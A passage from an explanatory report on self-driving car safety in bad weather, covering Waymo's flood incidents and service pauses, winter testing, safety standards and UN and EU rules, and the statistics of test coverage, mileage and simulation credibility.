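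### Keeping the cars away from floods

On the day the car was swept away, Waymo introduced an interim remedy that changed its maps and weather rules to keep its cars away from places and times with a higher risk of flooding on fast roads. This in effect narrowed the operational design domain. The recall report does not describe any change to how a car responds once it reaches water.

In a letter of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA noted that Waymo had not described the final remedy and required an amended report. Waymo said it was still developing the remedy and working on additional software safeguards. No description of a finished remedy appeared to be public by early December 2026.

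A sudden storm in Atlanta on 20 May exposed the weakness of the interim limits. It left an empty Waymo stuck in deep water before the National Weather Service had issued any warning or advisory, according to the company's account in CBS News' *Waymo expands service pause affecting Atlanta to 4 Texas cities*. AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026) reports that, during the same storm, a local journalist documented another Waymo driving her through flooded streets several times before leaving her stranded.

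Operators can use forecasts to keep cars out of high-risk areas, but rain can flood a single dip in the road within minutes. The car still has to recognise the water and respond safely when the forecast is wrong or late.

### Pauses in service

Waymo takes its cars off the road as a last resort. The company says it monitors forecasts, alerts and live conditions, and that its cars can drive in heavy rain but may pause during intense rain or when flash flooding is possible. It paused service in San Francisco in late December 2025 after a flash flood warning (KTVU, *Waymo pauses San Francisco service amid severe weather*). In May 2026, it paused service in six cities across the southern United States.

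On 18 November 2026, Waymo reduced its San Francisco fleet ahead of a storm but kept carrying passengers. The city centre received 58.7 mm of rain that day, close to the average for the whole of November, according to Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026). Waymo stopped the service shortly after 11 a.m., after water had trapped some cars. The mayor counted at least five stranded in flooded streets. One passenger waited half an hour at a flooded junction before remote staff moved the car into the right-hand lane.

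Videos showed other cars stopped in or near the water while traffic drove around them. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) describes them as seemingly unable or unwilling to continue. The public reports do not give enough detail to tell whether each car stopped at the edge of deep water or stalled in the middle. Stopping at the edge would avoid the San Antonio mistake, even if the car blocked the road, while stalling in the middle could mean the car had repeated it.

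Waymo acted sooner the following week, pausing its Bay Area service at 4 a.m. on 23 November because of forecasts of severe rain and exceptionally high tides, according to ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026). The city had asked people to avoid unnecessary travel.

| Date | Area | Reason for the pause | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late December 2025 | San Francisco Bay Area | Flash flood warning | After the warning |
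| May 2026 | Atlanta | Car stuck in floodwater | After the incident |
| May 2026 | Four Texas cities | Forecast of severe weather | Before the expected storms |
| 18 November 2026 | San Francisco Bay Area | Heavy rain and flooded streets | After cars became stuck |
| 23 November 2026 | San Francisco Bay Area | Forecast storms and high tides | Before the expected storms |

Pausing service early protects passengers and keeps roads clear for emergency services, but it makes the safety record harder to interpret. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars*, a report on the flood recall, cites Waymo data covering 170 million miles without a driver. That total isn't broken down by weather, and cars kept in depots during the worst storms add no miles to it. The record may therefore show that Waymo's service, including its pauses, is safe without showing that its cars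 could drive safely through the weather they avoided.

### How Waymo tests in snow

Snow is harder to avoid because it can stay on the ground for weeks in northern cities. In October 2025, Waymo described three ways it tests its cars for winter. It drives them on public roads in snowy areas such as upstate New York, Michigan's Upper Peninsula and the Sierra Nevada. It pushes them to their limits on closed courses, for instance by making them lose grip on ice. It can also simulate rare events in any season, such as the previous winter's snowfall in New Orleans.

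The tests cover more than perception. Waymo says its software distinguishes snow, slush, ice and normal road surface, and reduces speed, acceleration and braking when it detects less grip. Heaters and an automatic cleaning system keep the sensors clear, which addresses a problem Paek and colleagues had in South Korea, where snow covered their sensors within five minutes. The cars also share weather observations with the rest of the local fleet. Once a system has passed its tests, Waymo sets rules for when the cars may operate in local conditions.

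This combination covers several gaps in the individual methods. A closed course can provide real ice but little traffic, while public roads have both but offer rare events only by chance. In its account, Waymo does not give detection distances in falling snow, the number of failures, the threshold at which the cars must stop, or how often the simulator and closed-course results agreed.

By October 2025, the company had driven tens of thousands of miles in snow. Those miles can reveal faults and supply training data, but they are far too few to establish a low crash rate, since Tesla estimates that an average US driver covers about 700,000 miles between major collisions.

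Waymo opened its service in Denver, where snow is common, in September 2026. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026) reported that in late November the company was still testing in snow and winter conditions. Its new Ojai taxis are meant to handle bad weather better. It is unclear whether passengers in Denver can ride in light snow or whether Waymo stops the service whenever snow falls. Waymo's first winter there will provide many more snowy miles, which would be most informative if the company reported them by road condition, along with the hours it kept its cars parked.

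## Safety standards and the case that testing covered enough weather

Developers cannot test a self-driving car in all the weather it will encounter, so before release they have to argue from a limited number of tests that it will also be safe in untested weather. Engineers call a structured argument with evidence for each claim a safety case. New international rules require a safety case but leave the developer to propose how much testing in fog or rain is enough.

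### From a weather limit to an argument

Suppose a company wants to run robotaxis at up to 50 km/h in a city with occasional fog. Its argument would have five steps:

1. Define the operational design domain (ODD), for example rain up to 10 mm per hour and visibility of at least 100 m.
2. List the triggering conditions, which can turn a weakness in the system into dangerous behaviour. Drops on the lens and a low sun behind thin fog are examples.
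3. Test the car in these conditions, alone and in combination.
4. Estimate the risk from conditions missing from the list.
5. Monitor the cars after release, and revise the earlier steps when something unexpected happens.

The second step can require the company to revise the first. Li and colleagues estimated from fog-chamber tests that one LiDAR needs about 135 m of visibility to detect the darkest surfaces 25 m away. If the company used that LiDAR and put pedestrians in dark clothing on its list, it would have to raise its 100 m visibility limit, slow the cars down or show that another sensor detects those pedestrians.

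For the fourth step, past surprises give some guidance. Let N be the number of failures recorded so far, and N₁ the number of causes that have occurred exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate, a standard tool in statistics, is

chance that the next failure has a new cause ≈ N₁ / N

If the company has recorded 500 perception failures and 20 causes have each occurred only once, about 4 percent of further failures will have a cause the company has never seen. The estimate assumes that driving conditions stay the same, so failures recorded in summer are a poor guide to winter. It also doesn't measure how serious the new failures will be.

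### What the standards cover

The standard ISO 26262 covers faults such as a broken circuit or a software bug. A camera that works as built but cannot see through fog has no such fault. ISO's newer *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), also known as ISO 21448, covers dangers that arise from such design limits. Its scope includes dangers caused by weather, and it applies to driver assistance as well as driverless cars.

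The standard separates the weakness, the triggering condition and the harm. One of its examples is a motorway assistance system with a camera that checks whether the driver is paying attention. Harm occurs only if the driver is inattentive, one condition defeats the driver camera, and another makes the car steer wrongly. If each of the two camera failures occurs in one of every 1,000 trips and they are independent, both occur in one trip in a million. But a low sun could blind both cameras at once, so both could fail in as many as one trip in 1,000. A developer who multiplies the separate probabilities has to show that weather does not make the failures occur together.

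ISO 21448 also distinguishes scenarios that the developer knows about from those it doesn't. The developer tests the known dangerous scenarios and searches for unknown ones, using methods such as long road trials and simulation. The standard's table of contents lists restricting the system's functions and handing over control among the possible remedies. The 2022 edition added a chapter on monitoring after release. The developer must set an acceptance criterion, such as a maximum accident rate per kilometre based on traffic statistics. ISO does not specify the number. It currently lists the standard as due for revision.

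Three other standards support parts of the argument. ISO 34502 sets out a process for choosing test scenarios and groups the dangerous ones by whether they disturb perception, traffic or control of the vehicle. Rain can disturb perception by weakening LiDAR echoes and control by lengthening braking on a wet road, so a developer who follows the standard has to consider both. ISO 34503 provides a common vocabulary for describing an ODD, including rain, snow, fog and light. UL 4600, an American standard, covers the whole safety case, including the ODD, sensing, perception and machine learning. It requires independent assessment and measurable indicators that can reveal after release that a claim was wrong, but it sets no pass mark for driving in fog.

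It is less clear which standard covers deliberate attacks on perception. ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats, and its overview refers readers to ISO/SAE 21434 for attacks that exploit a vehicle's security weaknesses. Putting a sticker on a stop sign changes the scene but requires no access to the car's computers, so teams working to different standards could each assume that the other was testing for it.

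### The United Nations rules and their status

In June 2026, a UN forum on vehicle regulations approved the first global rules for fully automated driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* explains that the forum voted on the same requirements under two treaties. Under the 1958 treaty, a car approved in one member country can be sold in the others without further checks. The United States, Canada and China belong only to the 1998 treaty, which doesn't require members to recognize each other's approvals.

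The version under the 1958 treaty, Regulation No. 185, was not yet in force in early December 2026. A notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives the 62 member countries six months to object. The regulation takes effect when that period ends in late January 2027, unless more than one-fifth of them (at least 13) object. That seems unlikely after a unanimous vote.

The 1998 version has no direct legal force in the United States. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each country must start its own process to adopt all or part of the rules, but may report that it cannot adopt them. Neither version covers systems that a driver must supervise. A separate UN regulation for driver assistance, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, has its own annex on the credibility of virtual tests.

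The new rules rely on a safety case instead of a single performance threshold, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's summary of the January draft. Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes the paragraphs on testing, which require the manufacturer to explain how its scenarios give "reasonable coverage of the ODD and its boundaries" and to state the measures and targets it used. Assessors judge the combined results of virtual, track and road tests. Foretellix, which sells software for measuring coverage, concludes that miles driven are not evidence. That overstates the quoted paragraphs, which require road tests as one of three kinds of evidence.

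### What makes a simulation credible

A simulation can support the safety case only if its results are credible. A June 2026 amendment proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) would require manufacturers to document the scope of each set of simulation tools and identify its limitations. In a 30 April proposal summarised in the same source, the European Commission said that assessors could run their own confirmatory tests virtually but should keep them within the tools' capabilities. For example, a simulator that draws fog as a uniform haze should not be used as evidence for patchy fog.

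The EU already has detailed rules of this kind. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), a manufacturer of fully automated vehicles that uses simulation must:

- explain the simulator's assumptions, limitations and sources of uncertainty
- list the scenarios used to check it, with the limits of their parameters
- justify how far simulated results may differ from real ones for the purpose of the test
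- keep every version that produced data for certification
- make tests with random elements repeatable.

The permitted difference between simulated and real results depends on the safety margin. Suppose a car needs 40 m to stop and the simulator's detection distances can be wrong by 10 m. If the simulated car detects a pedestrian at 80 m, the error does not matter. If it detects the pedestrian at 45 m, the real distance could be 35 m, so the test has not shown that the car can stop in time.

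The EU does not approve self-driving cars on the basis of simulation alone. The approval authority must carry out or witness a minimum set of physical tests, and the manufacturer must demonstrate that perception is robust in adverse conditions. The minimum scenarios specify details such as a pedestrian crossing at 5 km/h, but not fog density or rainfall rate. Tests must take place in different environmental conditions within the operational design domain (ODD), and the manufacturer must satisfy the authority that the car remains under safe control in any conditions that were not tested. For rare weather, much of the evidence may therefore consist of documents and simulations.

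The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the US car industry's main trade group, supported adopting the global rules but objected to the draft's requirements for simulation. In its comments to NHTSA (2026), it called them too prescriptive because they extend to the qualifications of individual staff. It also said they set no clear benchmark for "sufficient" validation, so testing could go on without end. The second objection is stronger. Staff training is worth checking because people who don't understand a simulator's limits can misuse it, but a manufacturer cannot plan a test programme without knowing how much testing is enough. A single worldwide threshold would be hard to set, though, because a campus shuttle and a motorway lorry need different evidence. A draft guidance document, listed by GlobalAutoRegs as *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation*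 (2026), is meant to help authorities apply the rules consistently.

### Every pair of conditions in 25 tests

A target such as "95 percent coverage" means little until the manufacturer explains what it counted. Six weather factors, such as fog density, rainfall and the height of the sun, with five levels each, make 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations, but 25 well-chosen tests can include every pair of levels from two different factors.

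A tester can build such a set by numbering the levels of each factor from 0 to 4 and running the first two factors, a and b, through all 25 of their combinations. The other four factors take the remainders when a + b, a + 2b, a + 3b and a + 4b are divided by 5. If a is 3 and b is 4, for instance, the six levels are 3, 4, 2, 1, 0 and 4. The six factors form 15 pairs with 25 combinations each, or 375 in total. Each test covers 15 of these combinations, and no two tests cover the same one, so 25 tests are exactly enough.

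The set of 25 tests will reveal a failure that depends on one or two factors, if the failure occurs every time those conditions are present. It may miss a failure that depends on three, such as a camera that fails only when thin fog, a low sun and a wet road occur together. The six factors allow 2,500 combinations of three levels, and the 25 tests include 500 of them, so the chance that they include this one is 20 percent. Covering all combinations of three takes at least 125 tests. For a failure that needs four specific levels, the chance with 25 tests is only 4 percent.

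Testing a combination once may miss a failure, because the same weather does not always produce the same result. If a car fails on 10 percent of runs in a given combination, the tester needs 29 runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one failure. Repeating each of 25 tests 29 times takes 725 runs. Some combinations, such as heavy snow on a hot day, cannot occur, and removing them means rearranging the set so that it still covers every pair of conditions that can occur.

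### Counting conditions, miles or crashes

Pairwise coverage gives rare and common combinations of conditions the same weight, while exposure-weighted coverage counts each condition by its share of driving. The invented figures below, for one city, show how much the choice of measure matters.

| Weather | Share of miles | Crash rate per mile, relative to clear weather | Share of expected crashes |
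|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 90% | 1 | 45% |
| Rain | 8% | 5 | 20% |
| Fog | 1% | 50 | 25% |
| Snow | 1% | 20 | 10% |

A company that tests in clear weather and rain covers half of the conditions, 98 percent of the miles and 65 percent of the expected crashes. A company that tests in rain, fog and snow covers three-quarters of the conditions, 10 percent of the miles and 55 percent of the expected crashes. The first company could truthfully report 98 percent coverage without having tested the car in fog, where a quarter of its crashes would happen.

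Weighting by expected crashes comes closest to measuring safety, but it requires knowing the crash rates that the tests are supposed to measure. A developer can start with rates for human drivers and replace them as its own data accumulate. The human rates could be misleading at first, because glare or wet leaves may affect a camera differently from a person.

According to the annex that Foretellix quotes, manufacturers can measure coverage by the driving skills the car demonstrates as well as by the scenarios in the tests. If they measured only scenarios, 1,000 simulated drives in fog could count as covering fog even if the car never had to brake for a pedestrian. Those drives would not show whether the car can stop for a pedestrian in fog.

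### Three million foggy miles

Coverage measures the variety of the tests, while a claim about the crash rate also depends on their number. Suppose a car has a constant chance p of failing in each mile of fog, and the miles are independent. The chance of driving n miles without a failure is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 percent. Setting e^(−pn) equal to 0.05 gives

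p = ln(20) / n ≈ 3 / n

To show fewer than one failure per million miles in fog, the developer therefore needs 3 million foggy miles without a failure. If 1 percent of its driving is in fog, that means 300 million miles in total. A fleet of 1,000 cars, each driving 50,000 miles a year, would need six years, and a single failure would prolong the test.

| Failures in fog | Foggy miles needed | Total miles if 1% are foggy |
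|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 million | 300 million |
| 1 | 4.7 million | 470 million |
| 2 | 6.3 million | 630 million |

A car that only just meets the target will almost certainly fail the first of these tests. A car with half the permitted failure rate, or 0.5 failures per million miles, still has only about a 22 percent chance (e^(−1.5)) of completing 3 million foggy miles without a failure. At a tenth of the permitted rate, the chance rises to 74 percent, so a developer who wants to finish testing quickly needs a car much safer than the target requires.

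If the same 1 percent applied to Waymo's 170 million driverless miles, 1.7 million of them would be foggy. With no failures in those miles, the upper bound on the failure rate in fog would be about 1.8 per million miles. The true foggy mileage is unknown, so the actual bound could be quite different.

The assumptions behind 3/n are often wrong in bad weather. If 100 cars cross the same fog bank on one morning, their miles are not independent. When failures depend mainly on the kind of fog, the number of separate fog episodes matters more than the mileage. Three million miles from 3,000 episodes would support a bound of one failure per 1,000 episodes, which is much less reassuring. For the bound to hold, the test miles must also resemble later driving in speed, traffic and fog density, and the developer must notice every failure.

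A software update also breaks the assumption that p stays the same. Strictly, the count goes back to zero, because a new perception model may miss objects that the old one found. With monthly updates, the fleet of 1,000 cars would drive about 42,000 foggy miles on each version, enough to show only that the rate is below about 71 per million miles. Few developers would discard all their earlier evidence after a small change to the map display, but to keep using it after a change to perception, they would need to run both versions on the same recordings and closed-loop tests and examine every case where the new one does worse.

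EU rules require the car's recorder to log the software version, time and place of each event, but not the weather. An investigator can look up the weather afterwards, but data from a distant weather station may not match the conditions around the car.

### How simulation can reduce the mileage

A simulator can produce fog on every mile, so the developer no longer has to drive 99 clear miles for each foggy one. It can also start each test just before a hazard. But it replaces real miles only to the extent that it reproduces real failures. Let s be the share of real failures that would also occur in the simulator. If n simulated foggy miles produce no failures, then

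p < 3 / (s · n)

Three million simulated miles would support a claim of fewer than one failure per million miles if s is 1, but only fewer than two per million if s is 0.5.

The developer needs real failures to estimate s, the share of such failures that recur in the simulator. If the developer collects ten from roads, tracks and fog chambers, and all ten recur, it can be 95 percent confident that s is at least 0.74. It would then need about 4 million simulated miles, and its overall confidence would be somewhat below 95 percent because both estimates could be wrong. Without any real failures, the developer cannot estimate s this way, even if the simulator reproduces safe drives well. Missed detections that did not lead to a crash are more common and can be used instead.

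A single value of s can also hide a blind spot. If the simulator reproduces every failure caused by uniform fog and none caused by glare, more simulated miles will not uncover any of the glare failures. The developer has to make the comparison separately for each important kind of failure, and should include some real cases that its engineers did not use to tune the simulator.

A first step in checking a fog simulator is to compare detection distances in real and simulated fog of the same visibility, with dark targets included. The simulator should also predict whether the car stops in time, before the engineers see the real results. It should predict which of two software versions does better too, since the developer will rely on it after updates. There is reason for caution, because artificial fog matched real fog poorly in the segmentation tests, and simulated distances matched real ones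 poorly on the track.

### Keeping the car out of weather it cannot handle

A company that has not driven 3 million miles in fog can keep its cars out of fog. It then has to show that the cars recognise fog in time, which may take far less evidence. The same formula applies with encounters in place of miles, so if the system detects fog in all of 300 independent encounters, the company can be 95 percent confident that it misses fewer than 1 percent. The encounters have to include patchy fog, fog at night and other difficult kinds, but a test team could collect 300 in a few seasons.

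The European Commission requires a fully automated vehicle to recognise the limits of its operational design domain (ODD), including limits for rain, snow, fog and light, and to anticipate leaving it. On reaching a limit, the vehicle must stop in the safest possible place, normally braking no harder than 4 metres per second squared.

Anticipation matters because fog can begin abruptly. With a reaction time of half a second and braking at 4 metres per second squared, a car that can see only 40 m in fog can stop within that distance if it is travelling at about 58 km/h or less. A car approaching the fog at 100 km/h has to react about 78 m before the edge to slow to that speed in time. If it detects the fog only on entering, it spends more than three seconds driving too fast to stop within the distance it can see. Reports from cars ahead can provide earlier warning, but the first car to arrive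 has to rely on its own sensors. Forecasts may also come too late, as in the Atlanta flood.

The car must also be able to measure any weather limit set for it, which makes rainfall a poor choice. The developer could instead require the sensors to keep detecting mapped landmarks, such as signs and poles, from farther away than the car's stopping distance. This check would also detect mud on the lens. However, a reflective sign remains detectable in fog that hides a pedestrian in dark clothes, so the developer would need to add a wide margin to that distance or use darker landmarks.

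False alarms limit how cautious the system can be. If fog is present 1 percent of the time and a detector is right 99 percent of the time in both fog and clear air, half of its alarms will be false. Stopping for every alarm would leave cars standing in traffic, and the EU tests must confirm that a car does not block the lane by making too many safety stops. In real fog, a stopped car endangers the drivers behind it. Slowing down and leaving the road at the next safe place is often better than stopping at once, so the company still needs evidence that its car can drive a short distance in the weather it is trying to avoid.
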